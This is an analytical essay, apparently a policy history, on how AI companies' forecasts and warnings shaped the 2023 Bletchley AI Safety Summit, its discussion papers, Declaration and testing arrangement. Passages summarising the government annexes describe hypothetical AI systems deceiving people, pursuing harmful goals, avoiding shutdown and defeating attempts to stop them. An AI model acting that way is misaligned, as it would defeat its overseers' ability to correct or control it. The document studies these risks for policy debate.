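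The criticism continued after the summit. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture and said the government's view of AI safety had become too narrow, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). In May the government replied that everyone joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts of interest, Computer Weekly reported. Declarations disclose conflicts but do not remove them. The rule also applied to researchers at the institute, whereas much of the argument was about who had advised on policy in 2023.

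Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vets such appointments acknowledged a reasonable concern that people could see this one as offering "unfair access and influence". The appointment is not evidence of why he called a summit in 2023.

### Other reasons for a summit

GPT-4 might have changed ministers' minds without any help from company leaders. OpenAI released it about two weeks before the white paper, probably too late to change the text much, so ministers may have absorbed its significance only in April and May. ChatGPT, released with a much weaker model, is a less likely explanation. It came out in November 2022, weeks after Sunak took office, and had about 100 million monthly users within a few months, but ministers already knew about it when they published the white paper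 and still decided to wait.

Academics and campaigners were issuing warnings at the same time. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on its AI law, said that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the open letter in March. He said everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until then, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Tudorache was outside the British government and was defending a rival approach to regulation. But the Conservative MP Damian Collins did cite the letter in a Commons debate, where he argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. Hinton resigned from Google that spring to speak freely about the risks.

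The academics' influence is hard to separate from the executives', because both groups signed the extinction statement. When the government cited "leading experts" in June, it was citing all of them. The academics had less to gain commercially from making AI sound powerful. The executives were warning about their own products, which may be why their signatures caught Sunak's attention.

Sunak also had political reasons to host a summit. Britain had left the EU and was looking for influence elsewhere. The New Statesman reported at the end of May that Britain had failed to persuade the White House to set up a technology council like the one the United States had with the EU. Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that Sunak was expected to present Britain to President Biden in early June as the ideal hub for AI regulation, and that he seemed to have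 had limited success. Many researchers and campaigners told ITPro Today that Sunak was trying to court technology companies while the economy was weak. OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened London offices that spring.

Britain's wish for influence better explains why it wanted a summit than why the summit was about extreme risk. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak had chosen existential risk so that the summit would not duplicate work in other forums, such as the G7. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill (2023) suggested that Sunak might have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy. But Gill also thought people should take him at his word that the issue mattered, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

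The timing suggests that the public warnings most likely prompted the decision to hold a summit. British governments had wanted a leading role in AI for years without calling a summit on extreme risk, and ChatGPT alone had not persuaded ministers to act by March. The March letter, Hinton's resignation, the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement all came between late March and the end of May. However, GPT-4 was also new, and it helped prompt some of those warnings. The executives probably contributed to the decision, but no public document shows that Sunak would have decided differently without them.

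There is much less evidence that the companies' timelines mattered. The joint statement, the summit announcement and the London speech give no year for AGI or for any dangerous ability. Clifford came closest to giving a timeline when he explained to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee why Sunak had acted in the summer of 2023. He described that summer as "the calm before the storm" and said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that OpenAI and others would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. He added that more investment generally produced more capable models, but that neither the government nor the developers could say in advance what a particular model would be able to do.

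Amodei had made much the same argument in his August interview with Patel. Clifford may have got it from the companies or, since it was common in the industry, from his work as an investor in AI start-ups. He was also explaining the decision months later. Still, his forecast covered only the next generation of models, which gave officials about a year to learn how to test them.

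## What the Bletchley papers and Declaration took from the forecasts

The British government took the term for the summit's subject, and most of its definition, from people in or close to the AI companies. It made much less use of their timelines. Officials included two of the forecasts in a government paper, alongside doubts about them, and none of the forecast dates appeared in the Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed.

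### Where "frontier AI" came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) proposed rules for the most powerful models and presented "frontier AI" as its own term for them. Eight of the 24 authors listed a company among their affiliations: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI; Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho, Google DeepMind; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft; and Sara Hooker, Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. Yonadav Shavit of Harvard worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, including the lead author, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to a note on the first page, the authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim.

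"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon or escaping human control by deceiving people. The paper judged that the models on sale in mid-2023 did not yet have such abilities, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

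Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models differently. According to IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*, the companies meant large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition was based on capability and did not mention danger.

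In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The same month it published its scope note for the summit, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*. The *Introduction* defined frontier AI as versatile models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It acknowledged building on definitions from "civil society and corporate actors" but did not name any.

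The British wording is so close to the Forum's that officials are unlikely to have arrived at it independently. It is less clear who brought the phrase into government, since the companies, think tanks and the taskforce's advisers were all talking to one another that summer.

Officials did make one useful change to the Forum's wording by adding "match". The original covered only models that surpassed every existing one, so it arguably excluded GPT-4 and its rivals. The government's version also covered the best models of the day, which ministers could discuss and testers could examine.

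### A definition that needs no date

Because the British definition is relative, officials could plan for models that nobody had built without predicting when anyone would build them. The definition would still work if progress stopped, but there would then be little reason to hold a summit. Officials gave a reason in the scope note, where they wrote that models "many times more powerful" than the current ones might be released "soon", the closest they came to a timeline, and that this pace made urgent action necessary.

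This vagueness had diplomatic advantages. Governments that expected AGI in 2030 and governments that never expected it could both accept that some models were better than others. If Britain had defined the frontier by danger, the countries would have had to agree on which abilities were dangerous and which models had them. Anderljung and colleagues could not say where to draw the line between dangerous models and the rest, and conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use.

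A drawback of the relative definition is that a model drops out of the category when its rivals overtake it, even though it has become no safer. If a model could help someone carry out an attack in 2023, it could still do so years later, when it was no longer among the best and far more people could afford to run something like it. Anderljung and colleagues had seen this problem. They treated being among the most advanced models only as a first way of finding the dangerous ones, and expected regulators to extend the rules later to less advanced models with the same abilities.

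UK officials did not always apply their own definition of frontier AI consistently. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which accompanied the summit's discussion paper, said that systems would need better memory, planning and autonomy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". The leading models of October 2023 already met that definition, so the officials seem to have been thinking of models they expected in the future.

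### AGI in the discussion papers

The UK government published the discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, and two annexes on 25 October, a week before the summit. *Frontier AI* considered highly autonomous AI agents that could do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts. It took this description from OpenAI's charter, which it quoted in a footnote, and added that several leading companies wanted to build such systems and "believe that they may succeed this decade".

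For that belief, British officials cited two of the companies' public forecasts in an official paper: OpenAI's July post on superintelligence and Hassabis's remarks in May, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. They made clear whose forecasts these were.

The sentence combines two different predictions. OpenAI had written about superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the agents officials described. Hassabis had spoken of human-level AI in "a few years, maybe within a decade", which from May 2023 could mean 2033. "This decade" is OpenAI's timeframe, and a minister who read only the main text would not know that Hassabis had allowed a few more years.

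Officials also cited forecasts from outside the companies. In some surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave human-level AI more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. The three surveys had 406, 296 and 734 respondents, and officials acknowledged that critics had attacked the most recent one, partly for its response rate of only 17 per cent. They also wrote that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years, and that earlier predictions of imminent breakthroughs had often failed.

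The survey result and the sceptics' view are compatible. Someone who gives human-level AI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2035 still thinks it probably will not arrive by then. But that chance may be enough reason for a government to prepare.

On the next few years, officials were more confident, and they relied mainly on published trends. The computing power used in training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, the amount of training data was growing by more than 50 per cent a year, and better algorithms were roughly halving the computing power needed each year. Officials concluded that rapid progress would probably continue for several years, but that developers would need new approaches to keep up the pace after 2030. GPT-4 had reportedly cost $50 million in computing power. If spending kept tripling every year, they calculated, a single training run would cost $150 billion seven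 years later. (Tripling $50 million seven times actually gives about $110 billion, which hardly weakens the point.)

This is essentially the scaling argument that Amodei had given to the Senate, but officials could make it without relying on him. Elsewhere they did cite him, for the prediction that models could soon cost billions. They also quoted Anthropic in their discussion of market power, for its belief that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

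### How officials weighed the companies' word

Annex A shows that some of the forecasters also had direct contact with officials. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, prepared it between April and September 2023 with help from more than 50 experts. In the annex, the UK government thanks seven people from Google DeepMind, including Hassabis and Legg, one each from Anthropic and OpenAI, Geoffrey Hinton, and many academics. This work began before Sunak met the three chief executives in May, so that meeting was not the only way their views could reach the government.

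The experts' estimates for the first AGI ranged "from 2025 to 2070 to never". Several people at the leading laboratories considered some form of AGI possible within five to ten years, roughly 2028 to 2033. Officials did not name them, but Legg's forecast of even odds by 2028 and Hassabis's of "maybe within a decade" are both consistent with that range. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 had put the even-odds date for human-level AI much later, between 2040 and 2068.

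Officials advised readers to be wary of the shorter estimates. They wrote that many people who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not examine the models. Companies needed investors and users to believe that their models were powerful, and officials judged these incentives "highly likely" (80 to 90 per cent on the annex's probability scale) to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. The reference to private statements is striking because ministers had also heard from the executives in private.

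Officials also doubted that AGI was a useful concept for policy, because a model could be dangerous without matching people at everything, and experts would probably disagree about whether a given system qualified. They wrote about particular abilities instead. AGI may be absent from the Declaration because the host had already chosen not to use the term, rather than because another country objected.

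Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast about biology, the most specific of all the forecasts, does not appear in the papers, although the UK government discussed biological and chemical weapons at some length in the main one. It relied on academic studies and a forthcoming report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. Officials wrote that it was unclear whether AI models gave an attacker more help than a web search, because studies had not yet controlled for this. Anthropic's unpublished study had concentrated on knowledge that people could not find on Google. Either officials had not seen the results or they were unwilling to rely on evidence that readers could not check.

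The second annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments. Officials judged that the difficulty of obtaining physical supplies would "almost certainly" still hinder terrorists who wanted to use AI for sophisticated attacks. Their assessment stopped at 2025, when Amodei's period of concern began, so it neither supported nor contradicted his forecast. They thought technical progress was unlikely to slow before then, but were unsure how much practical difference better models would make. They noted that experts disagreed about whether generative AI was a step towards AGI.

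### Five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030, drawing on more than 30 experts from industry and academia. The scenarios differ in how capable AI is, who owns it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls it | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Autonomous agents that plan and carry out complex tasks | Open-source developers, after a late breakthrough | Cyberattacks, accidents and terrorists seeking biological weapons |
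| AI disrupts the workforce | Fairly narrow systems that automate many jobs | Large technology companies | Unemployment, poverty and a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Moderately capable systems that produce convincing fakes | Many companies, open-source developers and authoritarian states | Fraud, organised crime and foreign interference |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A system marketed as AGI that can do almost any mental task | One large company, with rivals close behind | Tests that cannot establish whether it is safe |
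| AI disappoints | Modest improvements on the systems of 2023 | Large laboratories, with smaller firms catching up | Lost investment, slow growth and continued misuse |

Only the "knife edge" scenario resembles the companies' forecasts. Even there, a company "claims" to have built an AGI as 2030 approaches, and people argue about whether it has. Officials gave this scenario no more prominence than the one in which investors lose interest in AI and move to nuclear fusion and quantum computing. They assigned no probabilities to any of the five and stressed that scenarios are not predictions.

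All five futures are troubled because officials deliberately left out largely benign outcomes and any new government action. They did this so that policymakers could test their own ideas against hard cases, and the choice does not show that officials were pessimistic. Officials were also willing to depart from expert opinion. Most of the experts consulted thought open-source developers would not catch up with the leading laboratories, but in the first scenario open-source developers make the dangerous breakthrough by combining several AI systems.

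### An existential threat that officials could not rule out

Annex A found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, meaning human extinction or the collapse of society. This is a weak claim, because it is difficult to rule out much when nobody can predict what a technology will do. Officials immediately added that many experts considered the threat highly unlikely.

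On the annex's probability scale, "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 per cent, which would be an alarming chance of extinction. Officials probably did not intend that meaning, because later in the annex they described these experts as seeing a "very low likelihood" and few plausible routes to disaster. But a reader who took the scale literally would be far more worried than the experts were.

Officials also wrote that, for a catastrophic loss of control to happen, an AI system would need control over something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and would have to defeat people's attempts to stop it. It might pursue a harmful goal and avoid being switched off. Alternatively, one company's model might come to run many vital systems and then fail, or people might gradually come to depend on systems they no longer understood. Someone who doubts the companies' more dramatic forecasts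 could accept the last two possibilities more easily, because neither requires an AI that seeks power. In the main paper, the UK government called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and argued for more research whatever its likelihood.

### The Declaration, passage by passage

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the benefits of AI and with harms that people already faced. The governments noted that AI was in use in housing, employment, health and justice, and called this "a unique moment to act". They affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing issues including human rights, fairness, privacy and bias. These are the first problems described as urgent in the Declaration, and the governments did not need forecasts to justify addressing them.

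The Declaration then defines the frontier in almost exactly the scope note's words. Four American companies had used this formula for their own trade body, and a little over three months later the EU and 28 countries, including China, endorsed it. New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The governments also included narrow AI that could cause harm, such as a model built for bioengineering, an addition that came from the British scope note. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately excluded narrow systems because they thought more targeted rules could deal with them.

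The Declaration then lists the dangers of misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that nobody fully understood the models' abilities or could easily predict them. The companies had warned about all of this, but so had academics such as Bengio, who used the same vocabulary, and Annex B had dealt with cyberattacks partly on the basis of intelligence assessments. The similarity between the Declaration's language and the companies' warnings therefore doesn't show that the governments took it from the companies.

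The strongest phrase in the Declaration is "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments saw a "potential" for such harm, whether deliberate or not, but did not estimate how likely it was. They avoided "extinction", which was in the statement that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in May, and "existential", which British officials had used a week earlier. Governments with different fears could accept "catastrophic" because it could describe the end of humanity or a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals.

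The Declaration gives no timeline, even in its sentence on pace, which refers to the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" and to accelerating investment. "Rapid" agrees with the companies' forecasts, but "uncertain" is closer to the British papers, in which officials had presented a range of dates from 2025 to never. Any finance ministry could observe the investment for itself.

The governments described "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of possible responses to them as "especially urgent", but they did not describe any particular restriction on AI as urgent. A company leader who expected superintelligence this decade and a sceptic who wanted better evidence before doing anything could both agree with the governments' statement.

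The governments assigned a "particularly strong" responsibility to developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems. They expected these developers to test and evaluate their models and encouraged them to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous abilities. The companies had already accepted much of this when they founded the Forum.

Some people at the companies had asked governments to go further. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed compulsory registration, a regulator with the power to punish, and licences for the most powerful models. OpenAI had proposed international inspections. These were the company proposals that would have constrained developers most, and the governments agreed to none of them. Instead, they wrote of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that could vary by country. The wording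 echoed the title of the British white paper of March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

Other passages have no obvious connection to the companies. The governments promised to help narrow the digital divide, support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and work through existing international bodies. Such commitments are standard in multilateral diplomacy, and Britain needed support from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia that had no frontier developers.

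The Declaration gives no date for any AI capability. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, set a threshold at which developers should stop, or propose a pause. The only future year in it is 2024, when the governments hoped to meet again. Negotiators may never have had a date to remove, since the scope note already lacked one. The companies' timelines got no further than a background paper that was not government policy.

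### What participants said about pace

Participants were more outspoken in the roundtables on 1 November. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the main points from eight sessions, as discussed with their chairs. It does not attribute points to individual speakers, so it shows which ideas were raised but not whether a company leader or a critic introduced them.

The session on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, dealt most directly with the pace of progress. Participants noted that the models' abilities were "far beyond what many predicted only a few years ago", and thought further surprises very likely as investment grew. In their judgement, past forecasts had been too cautious. That is a reason to take short timelines more seriously, though it does not establish when AGI will arrive.

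Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. Participants found current systems fairly easy to control, because they needed human instructions and generally failed at long plans. They agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but they were unsure whether anyone could ever build one that would substantially escape human control. The summary then repeats, almost word for word, Annex A's sentence that there is insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. It leaves out the annex's next point, that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely, and describes the question as an "active discussion" among researchers. The repetition suggests that British officials helped draft the summary, or that participants were working from the British paper.

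This group also went well beyond the Declaration, suggesting that governments might need to restrict some frontier development, or even pause parts of it, while safety research continued. In another session, on AI's effects on society, participants described the threat that known systems posed to democracy and human rights as "existential". Unlike the first group's concern, that threat did not depend on how fast the technology would improve.

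The tightest deadline came from a session on how developers should manage more powerful models, chaired by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary. Participants concluded that companies needed better safety policies "in months, not years". Scientists and officials discussing research agreed that "speed is of the essence". Neither discussion's summary includes what participants expected AI to do, or by when.

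On the second day, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden chaired a session on priorities for the five years to 2028, the year by which Legg had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The 2 November summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) covers trust, skills, public services and medicine, but includes no forecast of AI capabilities by 2028. The summary has only five points, so the organisers may have left out a discussion of AGI.

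Only one forecast had a date, and it covered just the following year. In its summary of the summit, the UK government stated that "considerably more powerful" models would come out in 2024, and reported that participants saw a "narrow window" for action. A few days later, Clifford gave MPs the same reason for hurrying. The companies were the obvious source, since officials had acknowledged in Annex A that developers might know more than anyone else about the timing and abilities of their next models. A release schedule is also easier to believe than a prediction of AGI, because the companies largely control whether they meet it.

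### The testing arrangement

The release schedule set the deadline for the summit's most practical result. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the arrangement that ten countries, the EU and the leading developers accepted on 2 November. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had endorsed the Declaration the day before but was not part of this arrangement.

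Governments and companies would work together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to have its tests ready in time for the models due in 2024. Each government would see that models developed in its own country were tested. This put most of the responsibility on the United States, where most of the companies were based.

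Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and a "historic" one in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). The statement is much more tentative. Participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments would "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results where they could do so safely. In its summary as chair, the UK government wrote more firmly that participants had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release.

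Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding, and the statement supports that description. The participants did not specify how much access testers would get, how long before a release they would get it, or what would happen if a model failed. A company could give the British institute a few hours with a model the day before its release and still claim to have cooperated.

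The supporting statements Britain published with the press release also vary in enthusiasm. Singapore agreed to develop tests with the British institute, while Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute's creation. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, welcomed voluntary commitments but warned that they "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

According to the UK government's summary, some participants had wanted stronger rules. Several suggested that voluntary promises would eventually need a basis in law. Others proposed that governments test models during training, or that developers prove a model safe before releasing it, perhaps once it reached a certain level of capability. The participants left these ideas for the summits in South Korea and France.

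## How executives and critics judged the urgency at Bletchley

The heads of the AI companies arrived at Bletchley amid a public quarrel about how alarmed governments should be. On 29 October, three days before the summit, Yann LeCun of Meta accused Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" to ensure that a handful of companies controlled AI, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. Two days later, Hassabis replied that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said. By the opening day he was calling the criticism preposterous, according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*.

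Several executives on both sides thought the summit worth holding, but they disagreed about what governments should do next. Some wanted immediate action against future dangers, some wanted governments to prepare but hold off on rules, and others wanted more attention to the AI already in use. An executive's level of fear was a poor guide to what he wanted. Elon Musk, for example, was one of the most alarmed but was in no hurry for rules.

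### Executives who wanted action now

Hassabis divided the risks into three kinds: near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by "bad actors", and the longer-term risk that people might be unable to control an AGI. He wanted to start discussing regulation early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". His argument is reasonable even if AGI is decades away, provided that international agreement takes a long time to reach.

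In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei asked governments to turn the best parts of policies like the one Anthropic had published in September into "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes". Under that policy, if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, the company would not release it, or train more powerful ones, until it had particular safeguards in place. Amodei called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He compared AI to a car industry in which any new model might unexpectedly have a rocket boost.

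Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, praised the summit as a place "where the groundwork gets laid" (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*). Altman also attended, but neither Perrigo nor Bloomberg quotes him. OpenAI's proposal for international inspections suggests that he belonged in this group, but he had made that proposal more than five months before the summit.

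These men's companies had something to gain. When Meta released its Llama 2 model in July, Fortune (2023) contrasted it with Google and OpenAI, which did not give their leading models away. Anthropic also kept its models closed. Limits on releasing powerful models would harm these three companies' businesses less than Meta's, and Anthropic would also have a head start under any law based on its own policy. However, Amodei acknowledged that some of the safeguards Anthropic had promised would need "research breakthroughs", which would be an odd commitment for a company that only wanted to slow down its rivals.

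### Executives who wanted to prepare first

Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said on the first day that AI was "one of the biggest threats" to humanity, according to STV News' *Elon Musk says AI one of the 'biggest threats' to humanity*. He said he was not pushing for any particular policy, but he wanted a neutral "third-party referee" who could observe the leading companies and raise the alarm. Governments would work out rules later, "in concert with the AI companies". He said "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight". He also mentioned a concern that governments could "jump the gun on rules before knowing what to do", DW's *AI* (2023) reported.

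On 2 November, after the summit closed, Sunak interviewed Musk at Lancaster House in London. *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023) describes a friendly conversation. A few hours earlier, Musk had posted a cartoon mocking leaders who claimed to take AI risk seriously. In person, he thanked Sunak and predicted the summit would "go down in history as being very important". *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he conceded developers would find regulation "annoying", but thought that "having a referee is a good thing".

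Musk had signed the pause letter in March and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Outside scrutiny of the leading companies and a delay in binding rules would both benefit a latecomer, but he had been giving the same warning for nearly a decade before he had xAI to promote.

Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, opposed a pause in training the next generation of models. He saw no evidence that models the size of GPT-4 presented "any significant catastrophic harms". But he said the industry would have to consider a pause very seriously "at some point over the next five years or so", because developers would soon be building far larger models. An immediate pause could have badly hurt Inflection, a young company competing with much bigger ones, but participants in the roundtable on loss of control shared his view of existing models.

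### Executives more concerned with today's AI

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, compared the fears about AI to past "moral panics" about video games, radio and the bicycle. In *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*, Forrest (2023) reports that Clegg called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour" but did not want speculation about the future to crowd out "proximate challenges". He preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. But he considered AI's possible role in the 2024 elections urgent, and wanted companies and governments to cooperate on it "right now".

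According to Fortune, Clegg had said in July that many existential warnings concerned models that "don't currently exist". This was true, but Amodei and Suleyman were talking about models they expected companies to build within a few years. Clegg's remark is a reason to be unsure about those models, but it doesn't justify waiting until they exist to prepare.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the model developer Cohere, hoped that the "doomer, X-risk, 'Terminator'-scenario discourse" would not dominate the summit and promised to steer it towards "practical, near-term harms". According to Mollman (2023), he had said in June that fears of extinction distracted people from the "real risks with this technology".

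LeCun's main concern was who would control AI. He thought open models would be "regulated out of existence" under the rules Hassabis and the others wanted, leaving a few companies from the American West Coast and China in control of the technology. He and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, joined about 150 others in signing a Mozilla statement that called open AI "an antidote, not a poison", according to OpenUK (2023).

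Rules against open models would have hurt Meta most. Cohere had recently raised money from Oracle and Nvidia. A company that sells today's models also benefits if customers see them as ordinary software. But not everyone at Cohere agreed. Sara Hooker, of its research arm, had co-written the July paper that proposed rules for frontier models.

### Distant dangers and present harms

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a "missed opportunity". They included Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and Mozilla. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes much of the letter. The signatories objected to a "closed door event" that concentrated on "remote" risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the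 rules. They said people were already losing their jobs because of algorithms, being unfairly profiled when they applied for loans, and living with "discredited predictive policing".

Critics also complained about who had been left out. Kate Bell of the TUC said it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shaped AI's future. At the summit, Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society guests came from the United States and Britain. Damini Satija of Amnesty International said in the organisation's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) that the agenda "clearly favours interests of the tech industry", and pointed out that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to catch people committing benefit fraud.

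The American government made a similar argument about present harms on the summit's first day. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons were profound threats that demanded global action. But she asked whether it was not also existential for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She was deliberately trying to broaden AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Defining AI safety was part of the first of the speech's three goals, according to the White House background note published by The American Presidency Project (2023).

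The usual reply is that governments can deal with both immediate harms and the risk of extinction. The philosopher Huw Price, who had helped lead Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that virtually everybody around the summit accepted the need to do both and that the argument was about "degree". Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had called for a pause, thought the two camps were drawing together. He said people worried about extinction had realised they needed those warning about immediate harms as allies to get any safety standards at all.

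People can care about both catastrophic risks and immediate harms from AI, but a two-day summit has limited time for them. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether one concern displaces the other, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, catastrophic headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical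 significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it.

This is good evidence about how the public reacts to a few headlines, but a minister choosing an agenda is in a different position. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and choice of experts as unsettled.

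The critics were right that the summit's agenda was narrow, because Britain had deliberately left bias and misinformation to other forums. But Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that had also signed the open letter, told Perrigo that the scope seemed to have widened at a late stage to include nearer risks, which she welcomed. The governments also put present harms near the top of the Declaration.

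To show that the summit did wider damage, critics would need an example of a government that dropped a bill or moved staff away from present harms because of frontier AI. The examples in the open letter showed that present harms were serious, but they did not show that the summit had slowed anyone's response to them. The United States addressed frontier AI and present harms together. In the week of the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that GZERO Media's *OK doomer* judged to do more about immediate problems than the Declaration did. Harris announced an American AI safety institute and $200 million from charitable foundations for causes including workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

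### Whether alarm helps large companies and delays rules

Critics disagreed about how the alarm would affect regulation. LeCun feared rules too strict for open models to survive, while Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute feared there would be no rules. Mittelstadt said that frontier AI should not be an excuse for failing to regulate today's systems, and asked why there was "such a reluctance to take any steps towards hard regulation", according to Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment' or largely symbolic* (2024). Both men could be right only if governments regulated future models heavily and current products hardly at all. Kak expected regulation that "further entrenches industry interests".

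Supporting LeCun's charge would require evidence that a rule shut out open or smaller developers and that large companies lobbied for it for that reason. Bletchley produced no such rule. Its testing arrangement was voluntary, and Meta joined it. OpenAI's May proposal, however, might have applied to an open model as powerful as the leading closed ones. LeCun was warning about rules that might come later, and Bletchley did little to settle the matter. Jess Whittlestone, a delegate from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, said the summit had not left enough room to find much agreement on open models.

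The fear of delay has more support, but the order of events doesn't fit the claim that alarm caused the delay. Britain did go without rules for foundation models, but ministers had already called such rules premature in March, before Sunak took up the warnings about extreme risk. The alarm may have made the policy easier to defend by giving ministers a testing programme to point to. Other governments had their own reasons to hold back. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told DW, "We want the best technology, not the best regulators".

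Alarm can also lead to binding rules. Biden's order required companies to notify the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results before releasing the models. Harris said the companies' voluntary promises were only "an initial step" and called for legislation. She said some technology companies had put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing when they lacked strong oversight.

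*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) attributes the shift in focus towards catastrophic risk partly to American technology companies. It calls their involvement a boon, because rules are unlikely to work without their support, but also a barrier to serious discussion of more immediate risks such as election disinformation.

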